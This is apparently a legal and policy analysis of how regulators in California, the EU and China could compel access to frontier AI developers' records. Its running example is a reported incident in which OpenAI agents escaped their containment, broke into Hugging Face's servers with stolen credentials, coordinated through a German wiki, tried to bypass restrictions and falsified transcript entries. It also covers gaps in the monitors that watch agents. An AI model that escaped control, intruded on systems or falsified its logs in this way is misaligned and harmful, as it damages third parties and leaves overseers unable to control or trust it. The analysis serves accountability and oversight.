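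The deception must also be aimed at the developer. According to KQED, the models exploited an unknown flaw in a service that fetched software, then moved between machines on OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. This subverted OpenAI's controls, but it looks more like a break-in than deception. Using stolen credentials is closer to deception, but KQED describes the models doing that to Hugging Face. An auditor would want to search OpenAI's logs for agents that deleted records, disguised their traffic or passed off stolen answers as their own work.

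The exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggests, because it applies only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment. As Arnold and Llerena point out, nothing public suggests that it planned for an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that it invites a model to get round controls when it runs a hacking test with the safeguards off, but the test was about the controls in the tasks, not OpenAI's own. California's reporting form also includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use, which would make little sense if the law excluded everything that happens before release.

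Arnold and Llerena expect catastrophic risk to be the hardest part to prove. The break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state could answer that the law requires evidence of increased risk, not of the harm itself. The definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the break-in involved both. But California would still have to show that the incident made harm on that scale materially more likely. It would probably need experts to explain what the same agents could have done to a hospital or a power company.

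OpenAI had to judge first whether the incident qualified for reporting. On 20 July it linked its models to the break-in, so if the incident qualified, the 15-day reporting limit ended on 4 August at the latest. Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, although the office doesn't have to review their reports. If Hugging Face had done so, the office could have formed its own view without waiting for OpenAI.

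In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. TNW reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. The request suggests that OpenAI doubted whether the current law covered such cases, but it doesn't establish that the law excludes them. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident as California does, so the same uncertainty will arise there from January.

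### The European Union's research exclusions

The EU AI Act has two research exclusions that could apply to the July tests. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service.

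The European Parliament and Council's text amending the Act, dated 8 July 2026, left both exclusions unchanged. Three days after that date, OpenAI's agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI would struggle to use Article 2(6) if the research model had any other purpose, because the article requires research to be the "sole" purpose. California's evaluation exclusion, by contrast, allows a secondary commercial purpose. The Article 2(6) exclusion would fail if staff also used the model to write code for ChatGPT, or built it to prepare a future product.

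Article 2(8) fits the July tests better, because it expressly covers testing. It doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that the tests became real-world tests when the agents reached the internet. That argument would be weak, because the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system outside a laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents contained. The argument would be stronger against a developer that deliberately tested an agent on the internet.

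### Whether internal use counts as placing on the market

Most of the Act's duties on models depend on a company "placing on the market" a model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that companies often do this, in the legal sense, just by using a model internally. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. The argument runs as follows:

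1. A company "puts into service" an AI system when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
2. An AI system is a model combined with other software. Frontier developers usually give their internal models tools and permissions, which makes them systems.
3. According to Recital 97 of the Act, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
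4. The duties on models therefore apply from then on, even if no customer ever uses the model.

Pistillo reads both research exclusions narrowly, so that Article 2(8) stops applying once a company starts using the system internally. For Article 2(6), Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. The equivalent in AI might be training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw. Research aimed at improving products would remain covered by the Act. Pistillo admits that size is an uncertain guide, since some scientific research, such as that at the Large Hadron Collider, is done on a huge scale.

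Another argument is that if the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would regulate weaker internal tools and leave out the most capable ones.

The best contrary reading starts with Article 2(1), which applies the Act to companies that place systems on the market or put them into service but, for models, mentions only placing on the market. Legislators used both expressions in the same sentence, so they presumably meant the difference. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from the definition of a general-purpose model.

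Pistillo's argument is weakest where it relies on Recital 97. A recital can help to explain an article but can't override it, as Pistillo accepts when rejecting a broad reading of a different recital. Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model when used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) acknowledges that the question remains open.

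The European Commission takes a position between the two. Its *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market if it is used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that maintains the code behind ChatGPT could therefore count. The Commission will base its enforcement on this interpretation, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

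Pistillo's argument is persuasive for a model that a company's staff in Europe use every day. It is weaker for OpenAI's research model, because OpenAI can say that it was still testing the model and that nobody used it in the EU. Pistillo acknowledges that it's unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union".

### Reaching the July tests through GPT-5.6 Sol

The Commission has a simpler way to examine the tests through GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the break-in. OpenAI was already selling a version of Sol, and if it had placed the model on the EU market by then, Article 2(8) no longer protected tests of it.

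Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, a company should continue developing or using such a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Testing Sol with its safeguards off was part of that model's life, so the Commission could ask how OpenAI judged the risk before resuming its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

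Two facts could weaken this approach. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to the research model, so it could argue that the risk assessment for Sol was adequate. It also isn't publicly clear which model versions were on the EU market. The Commission declined to say when asked in September, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

The research model might legally count as a version of Sol. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life starts with its main pre-training run, the long first stage of training on a large body of data, and includes anything the same company later develops from that run. If the research model and Sol came from one run, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had already placed the research model on the market, even though the company never released it. OpenAI has said that the two are comparable in scale, but not whether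 they share a pre-training run. The Commission could settle this with one question in a formal request for information.

The guidelines are less helpful on what a company must do before release. The Commission had said the AI Office would clarify this, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found no significant explanation in the final text. Companies and others have also asked for more detail on the research exemptions, according to Interoperable Europe, an EU website.

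A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations in training, a tenth of the American threshold. This duty can arise long before release. But a developer that considers its model a research prototype might decide that the duty doesn't apply, and the Commission might never hear of the model.

### OpenAI's report about a German wiki

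OpenAI has sent the Commission at least one report about agents whose legal status is unclear. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of its agents used DseWiki, a dormant German site for software developers, to leave each other messages, links and answers. Four researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). Some agents tried to bypass their restrictions and exploit flaws in the site.

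OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning the agents had behaved in ways the company didn't intend. Two days later, a Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had filed an incident report. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) calls the Commission's response an investigation, but the spokesperson said only that the Commission was examining the report and following the situation.

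The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the date matters because Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. OpenAI may have met its duty if they told the Commission at once, but the delay would be much harder to defend if they waited until the researchers published their findings.

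It is also unclear which duty OpenAI was fulfilling. The Code of Practice sets a reporting deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so neither deadline obviously applied. OpenAI may have filed the report as a precaution.

Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said whether the agents ran on models that were on the EU market. If they ran only on unreleased models, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to file a report. OpenAI did file one, but that doesn't concede that it had to, since companies can also report voluntarily. Still, the Commission could reasonably ask OpenAI why it reported agents that had misused a wiki if it believes its internal models are outside the Act.

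### Offering a service to the public in China

China's interim measures on generative AI instead apply to organisations that offer a service to the public. Article 2 excludes those that develop or use the technology without offering such a service.

The exclusion depends on whether the public in China can use the model, not on whether the work is research. A company could use a model to run its whole business and remain outside the measures as long as the public couldn't use it. A university that put an experimental chatbot online for anyone in China would be covered, even if its purpose was purely scientific. Officials therefore have little reason to argue about purpose, but they can't use the measures to examine a dangerous model that stays inside a company. They would have to use China's cybersecurity law or its rules on research ethics instead.

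The same model can therefore have a different status in each place:

| What the developer does with a model | California: deployed? | EU: placed on the market? | China: offered to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lends it to a testing institute for evaluation | No | Probably not | No |
| Lets selected companies use it in their work | Yes | Yes, if it supplies companies in the EU | Unclear |
| Releases a free "preview" to anyone | Yes | Yes, if people in the EU can use it | Yes, if people in mainland China can use it |
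| Uses it only internally, for work its products depend on | No | Yes, on the Commission's reading | No |
| Only tests it, and never releases it | No | Disputed | No |

### "Preview" and "experimental" releases

Developers often call a model a "preview" or "experimental" when they first release it. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model and published its model card, the document describing its safety tests, only weeks later. California's SB 53 was not yet in force. The law would now require Google to publish its report by the time it deployed the model, and it makes no exception for experimental releases. Google could argue that it wanted users' feedback to evaluate the model, but evaluation is hardly the primary purpose if millions of people are using the model for their own work.

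The label matters even less under the EU's test. Supplying a model for use in the course of a commercial activity counts as making it available, whether or not anyone pays, so a free preview can trigger the same duties as a paid product. Limiting who gets the preview can matter, though. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so officials would need to know whether any of them were in the EU.

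### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also avoid a duty by deciding that a model falls below a threshold in its own safety framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework required extra safeguards at that rating against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

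OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

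OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently.

This was a legal dispute because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A false statement about compliance doesn't violate the law if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but the duty to comply has no such exception. So OpenAI could have broken the law even if it misread its framework in good faith. If the safety report changed the rule instead of clarifying it, OpenAI may also have had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

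California's attorney general wouldn't say whether there was an investigation. An investigator could compare the framework's text with earlier drafts, internal emails and OpenAI's treatment of other models. The company's reading would be much more credible if staff had always understood the two conditions to go together, but it would look like an excuse if they had planned for the safeguards until the release date came close.

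The Hugging Face break-in made OpenAI's position harder to maintain for its newer models. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that the agents worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, took this as clear evidence of long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The break-in gives officials a good reason to ask whether the substitute tests work, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, which was a different model.

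Some experts also thought the models had reached the framework's "critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by building working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. A model can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new attack strategy when given only a general goal. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the critical level. An auditor would have to examine both criteria, because a model that didn't meet one could still meet the other.

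### How California handled Tesla's label

California has already dealt with a company, Tesla, that described its technology differently to different people. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires permits and crash reports from companies that test autonomous cars. Its rules start at Level 3 on a widely used industry scale, where the car can drive itself in some conditions without a person constantly watching. Tesla told the DMV that its "Full Self-Driving" software was only Level 2 (driver assistance), so the rules didn't apply.

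The scale favours the manufacturer because it classifies a system by what the maker designed it to do, not by what it does. The DMV initially accepted Tesla's classification, but in January 2022 it told the company it was reconsidering, citing software updates, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the views of outside experts. This evidence concerned how the software worked and how people used it, so Tesla couldn't change it by restating its intentions.

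The DMV still hadn't reclassified Tesla's software when it ruled against the company's advertising in December 2025. It adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled customers, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars. Tesla avoided the suspension by changing its marketing, but the state didn't obtain the crash reports that a Level 3 classification would have required.

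An attorney general looking into GPT-5.3-Codex could make a similar comparison. OpenAI advertised the model as able to take on long-running tasks, while arguing that it lacked the long-range autonomy that would have required more safeguards. Both may be true, since a task can run for hours without reaching OpenAI's threshold. But OpenAI should be able to produce test results showing where it set that threshold, and a dated record showing that it did so before the release.

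## Answering legal objections to compelled access

Even if a law clearly covers a safety decision, the developer can argue that officials have no right to see its records. Courts have rarely ruled on such arguments from AI companies, so most of the answers come from cases about other businesses, such as salt producers, hotels, pesticide makers and drug companies.

### Unreasonable search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. But an agency doesn't need a warrant, or evidence of wrongdoing, to demand documents by subpoena. Under *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a federal agency must have authority to investigate, and its demand must be definite enough and reasonably relevant. California's courts apply a similar standard to the attorney general.

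A subpoena for OpenAI's June alert and its messages about the July restart would easily meet this standard, but a demand for all 50 petabytes of data the company was searching for incidents probably wouldn't.

Officials face more legal difficulty when they demand to see records immediately. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on request and made refusal a crime. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down this rule 5–4. It held that, outside emergencies and similar cases, a business must have a chance to get "pre-compliance review before a neutral decision maker" (quoted in Constitutional Law Reporter, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*). A law that let inspectors fine a developer on the spot for refusing to open its logs would have the same defect.

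This problem is easy to fix. JD Supra's *Hotels Need Not Provide Guest Registry* explains that if a hotel owner refuses to hand over the guest register, an officer can issue an administrative subpoena at the hotel. The owner can then ask a judge to cancel it before facing any penalty. The Court also said that police who suspected tampering could guard the register until the hearing. An AI law could similarly require the developer to preserve its logs while a judge considers the demand.

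Inspectors normally need a warrant to enter an office against the owner's wishes. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), they can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that they chose the business under a neutral inspection plan. A plan to inspect every large developer once a year should qualify.

Inspectors can sometimes enter a business without a warrant if its industry is "closely regulated". In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because they don't pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015).

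Frontier AI might one day qualify as a "closely regulated" industry if legislators made detailed findings about its dangers and set firm limits on inspections. Developers would object that the first American law on frontier safety took effect only in January 2026. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court warned against relying only on how long the government had regulated an industry, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could then never qualify. Legislators would still be unwise to depend on the "closely regulated" argument. Giving companies a quick hearing would delay an audit by days or weeks, but a court that rejected the argument could strike down the inspection power altogether.

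### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test for a law that dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few laws pass.
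- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test**, named after a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising, is the most lenient. It covers factual, uncontroversial disclosures that aren't unduly burdensome.

Developers' best precedents are two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report to the state on how they define categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses report on how their products might harm children. It applied strict scrutiny in both cases, even though the reports on harm to children were confidential. A developer could argue that a report on its model's "catastrophic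 risk" also forces it to give an opinion on a contested subject.

A later ruling helps auditors more. Oregon requires drug companies to tell a state agency why they raised certain prices, including the main factors behind the decision. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. Judge Koh wrote that the two California laws had made companies take positions on political controversies, whereas Oregon asked for economic information about the companies' own products. Asking a drug company why it raised a price is quite similar to asking OpenAI why it resumed a test.

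Koh also argued that a report to an agency should generally be easier to defend than a statement to the public. A company that fills in a government form doesn't have to deliver the government's message to its own customers. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of past donations had reached charities, but it suggested that the state could collect and publish the fundraisers' financial reports itself. Two other appeals courts have upheld duties to report cash payments to the tax authorities and investments to the securities regulator.

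The Ninth Circuit didn't make this reasoning a binding rule, because Oregon's law also survived the stricter approach the drug companies wanted. That leaves the question open for models that aren't for sale. The court treated Oregon's reports as commercial speech because they concerned drugs on sale. OpenAI never meant to sell its research model, so it could argue that a report on the model isn't commercial speech and that strict scrutiny applies.

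Auditors can avoid much of this problem by asking for existing records. OpenAI doesn't have to express a new opinion when it hands over an alert or a staff message.

The first major test of an AI disclosure law is xAI's lawsuit to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the decision in *X.AI v. Bonta*. The judge found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. Applying intermediate scrutiny, the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win but found that it hadn't shown it was likely to.

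The appeal seems to be going in California's favour. At a hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit's judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

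The Supreme Court could still change the rules. The drug companies have asked it to overturn the Oregon ruling, and in June the Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the case, according to *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026). xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) supports the drug companies, arguing that the right to stay silent covers facts as well as opinions, and that the lenient tests don't apply to a company that isn't already advertising or selling something. If the Court agreed, states would struggle to defend even a requirement to report confidentially on a safety decision. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues instead that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about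 commercial products.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect disclosures to products where possible, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. An incident report could therefore cover when an alert arrived, who saw it, which tests OpenAI ran and who approved the restart. The auditor could then decide whether the restart was reasonable, without making the company judge its own conduct.

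Legislators should also keep confidential reports and published statements in separate clauses, and provide that each survives if a court strikes down the other. In the Oregon case, the trial judge had struck down the whole reporting requirement after hearing arguments about one part of it, because the state waited too long to raise the possibility of separating the parts.

### Retaliation and private associations

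A company may also have a First Amendment defence against a subpoena if officials are using the subpoena to punish it. In *Media Matters for America v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Texas's attorney general from enforcing a demand for a media watchdog's records. The court found that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting on X. Anthropic could make this argument against a federal demand more credibly than most developers because it has publicly fought the Trump administration. An audit triggered by a fixed schedule or a defined incident is easier to defend because officials don't choose whom to investigate.

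Subpoenas can also intrude on private associations. *Justices Rule NJ Info Demand Chilled Anti-Abortion Speech* (Baranauckas, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously revived a challenge by a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centres to a New Jersey subpoena for donor information. A developer might cite that ruling if officials asked for its staff's contacts with campaign groups, but it would help little against a request for containment logs.

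### Trade secrets

A trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data in order to sell pesticides, and objected when the agency planned to publish some of it and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

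| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could using or disclosing it be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No guarantee of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that Monsanto marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited protection, with the permitted uses set out in advance | No, if the agency kept to those terms |

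A promise of confidentiality makes it easier for a company to hand over its secrets, but it also binds the government. If a law promised to keep everything confidential, the government might later have to pay compensation for publishing a finding that revealed a secret. Before the government collects any information, legislators should specify who may see it, which other agencies and testing institutes may receive it, and what an auditor may publish.

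The developer's best reply is that Monsanto chose to submit its data in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide, while AI companies generally don't need permission to sell a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special government benefit. It distinguished *Monsanto* because pesticides, unlike raisins, are hazardous. A model that can break into another company's servers seems closer to the pesticide, but no court has decided this.

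Companies have had mixed success with takings claims against disclosure laws. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that allowed the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit rejected the drug companies' claim that publishing their trade secrets in the public interest would always be a taking. The court considered the economic impact, the companies' reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. In its brief, xAI objects that the court gave companies in "highly regulated" industries too little protection. AI developers might have stronger expectations of secrecy than drug companies because governments have regulated them much less.

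xAI's own takings claim failed at the first stage. The judge accepted that training data could be a trade secret, but xAI hadn't shown that its own was distinctive, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). An access law should similarly make a developer justify each claim of secrecy. Drug companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their Oregon reports by December 2023. The state had published none of them when the Ninth Circuit ruled, so the companies had little reason to be selective.

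Developers might also argue that an inspection is itself a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land. But the Court said that health and safety inspections generally aren't takings when the government can require access as a condition of a benefit such as a permit. A law would be safest if it limited visits to what the inspection required and let auditors examine model weights on the company's own computers, without copying them.

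### Legal privilege and the right to silence

A developer can have its lawyers review an incident and then claim that the review is privileged. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected employees' communications with company lawyers who were investigating possible bribes abroad. A federal appeals court went further in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), holding that an internal investigation can be privileged if getting legal advice was one of its significant purposes, even if government rules required the investigation.

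If OpenAI's lawyers had interviewed the on-call staff after the Hugging Face break-in, an auditor probably couldn't obtain the interview notes. But attorney-client privilege protects communications, not the facts in them. Under *Fisher v. United States* (1976), a company can't make an existing document privileged by giving it to a lawyer, so an auditor could still obtain the June alert, the server logs and the staff's messages to each other. An official with the power to question witnesses could also ask the person who approved the restart what they knew on 7 July, but not what they later told a lawyer.

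Courts may also reject a claim of privilege if the company would have commissioned the same report anyway. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers oversaw a report by the security firm Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it. Mandiant had already been under contract to do similar work before the breach, and the bank had shared the report with regulators and about 50 employees.

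Legislators can reduce disputes over legal privilege by requiring developers to write a factual record of every serious incident. A developer would be writing the record to comply with the law, so it couldn't easily claim that the record was legal advice. The law should also require developers to list any documents they withhold as privileged, so that a judge can check the claims.

A company may worry that showing a privileged report to one agency will force it to show the report to everyone who sues. Federal banking law (12 U.S.C. § 1828(x)) lets a bank give privileged material to its regulator without losing the privilege against others. Congress could extend the same protection to frontier developers. A state could pass a similar clause, but a federal court hearing a federal claim might not apply it.

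The person who approved the restart could also refuse to answer questions if the answers might help convict them of a crime such as hacking. OpenAI itself has no such right, and under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an employee who keeps company records can't withhold them on this ground. A law could let officials compel the testimony if they promise not to use it to prosecute the witness, but prosecutors should have to agree first.

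### Rights of defence in the European Union

Companies under investigation by the European Commission have rights of defence, which the EU's courts have developed mainly in competition cases. The Commission's powers over AI models resemble its powers to demand information in those cases, so judges would probably start from the competition rulings.

In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company supply facts and documents, even if they help to prove an infringement, but can't make it admit the infringement. The Commission may therefore ask OpenAI when its staff saw the June alert and what they did next. It shouldn't ask why OpenAI failed to assess the risk properly, because OpenAI couldn't answer directly without admitting that it had failed.

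The Commission must also give specific reasons for a request. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court annulled a long request for information because the reasons were too vague to show what the Commission suspected. In a request about the July tests, the Commission should name the incident and the AI Act duty that OpenAI may have broken.

EU law gives less protection to lawyers' communications than American law does. *AM & S Europe v Commission* (1982) protects a communication only if it relates to the company's rights of defence and involves an independent lawyer entitled to practise in Europe. *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010) confirmed that a company's own lawyers don't qualify. The Commission might therefore be able to obtain an incident review written by OpenAI's legal department or an American law firm when an American agency couldn't. OpenAI could cite a 2024 ruling on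 a Luxembourg law firm, in which the Court of Justice protected legal advice more broadly, but that case concerned outside lawyers and wouldn't clearly help with advice from the company's own staff.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code. They must request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. A developer can't use the article to refuse all access, but it can argue that a request is too broad, for example if officials demand a model's weights when its logs would be enough. The article also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement with them that protects it adequately.

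### Records and staff in another country

Article 54 of the AI Act gives the Commission a contact in Europe by requiring model providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market. The representative must keep the model's technical documentation for ten years and give the AI Office the information it needs to check compliance. But the representative may never have seen the internal messages about a decision made in San Francisco.

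If the company refuses and the Commission fines it, national courts in the EU can enforce the fine against the company's European assets under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. American courts traditionally don't enforce other countries' penalties.

Other countries need to state clearly that their access powers extend abroad. In *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the UK Supreme Court ruled that British investigators couldn't demand documents held overseas from an American company that had no business in the UK, because Parliament hadn't clearly given them that power. A British law on frontier AI should expressly cover records held abroad and require each developer that sells models in the UK to name an accountable person there.

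A developer may also say that its own country's law forbids it to comply. A US export-control order like the one of June 2026 could make it illegal for OpenAI or Anthropic to give the Commission access to a model without a licence. The US Supreme Court considered the reverse situation in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987) and held that a French law against disclosure didn't prevent an American court from ordering a French company to produce evidence. European judges could take the same approach, but their order wouldn't protect the company's staff from prosecution in California.

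An access law can't remove this conflict, but it can require the developer to identify the foreign law it relies on, apply for any licence it needs, and hand over everything the foreign law doesn't cover. Even if the Commerce Department blocked access to a model, OpenAI might still be free to send the Commission its messages about the restart.

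## Getting and judging the evidence

An auditor who overcomes the legal objections still has to know which records to ask for and how to tell if any are missing. Reconstructing one decision takes six kinds of evidence, illustrated here with OpenAI's decision to resume its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July 2026.

| Evidence | What to ask OpenAI for | How a gap would show |
|---|---|---|
| The rule in force that day | The safety framework and the internal rules on stopping and restarting tests, as they stood on 7 July | Comparing two versions reveals a change that the company's own list of changes leaves out |
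| Test results and logs | Results of every run since late May, with the raw logs | Run numbers skip, or an event in one log has no counterpart in another |
| The decision record | Messages or minutes showing who approved the restart and what they had read | The runs began before the approval, or the only memo dates from after the break-in |
| Recorded dissent | Objections, comments on drafts and the replies to them | Staff describe an argument in interviews that the file doesn't mention |
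| Safeguards actually running | Settings and monitoring output for 7 July | The monitor processed less activity than the models produced |
| The model as it then was | The same weights, tools and settings | Repeating some of the original tests gives clearly different scores |

Auditors should compare the full texts of a company's successive safety policies, because the company's own summary of changes can omit an important one. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having defined the fourth in the detail it had promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the main version history didn't mention the dropped promise, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. Anthropic replied that an October 2024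 revision had changed how the levels worked.

An auditor can check whether logs are complete by picking items from one record and looking for them in another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work at the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research, did this for the Hugging Face break-in. They had a copy of the messages that OpenAI's agents had sent each other, and separate transcripts of what each agent did. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the moment when an agent wrote each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' messaging activity between 7 and 13 July. They also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, mostly as small and obvious experiments. So an auditor should prefer logs that the model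 under test couldn't alter.

A file with no recorded dissent is harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody objected to the restart, or nobody wanted to object in writing. The auditor could compare it with the company's files on other contested decisions. If those contain objections and this one doesn't, the company should explain why.

A company can truthfully say that it monitors its agents even if the monitor misses much of what they do. According to the blog rud.is (2026), which analysed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, only about half of the text from the company's agent tools passed through its fuller monitor at some point, and about 50 cases a week reached human reviewers. Auditors can also test a safeguard by attacking it. METR lists a three-week exercise, published in October, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.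 But a test in the autumn can't show which safeguards were switched on in July, so the auditor would still need the July settings.

The model itself may be the hardest evidence to get. According to The Decoder, METR wants incident investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. Wijk and colleagues could not run OpenAI's research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

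### Four levels of assurance

Few auditors will get everything in the table, so they need a way to state how far their conclusions can be trusted. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

- **AAL-1:** The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At OpenAI, the auditor might conclude that a model can carry out certain attacks under stated test conditions.
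- **AAL-2:** The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and can draw conclusions about risk across the company.
- **AAL-3:** The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted, and so can be more confident about the company's systems and procedures.
- **AAL-4:** The auditor can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything significant.

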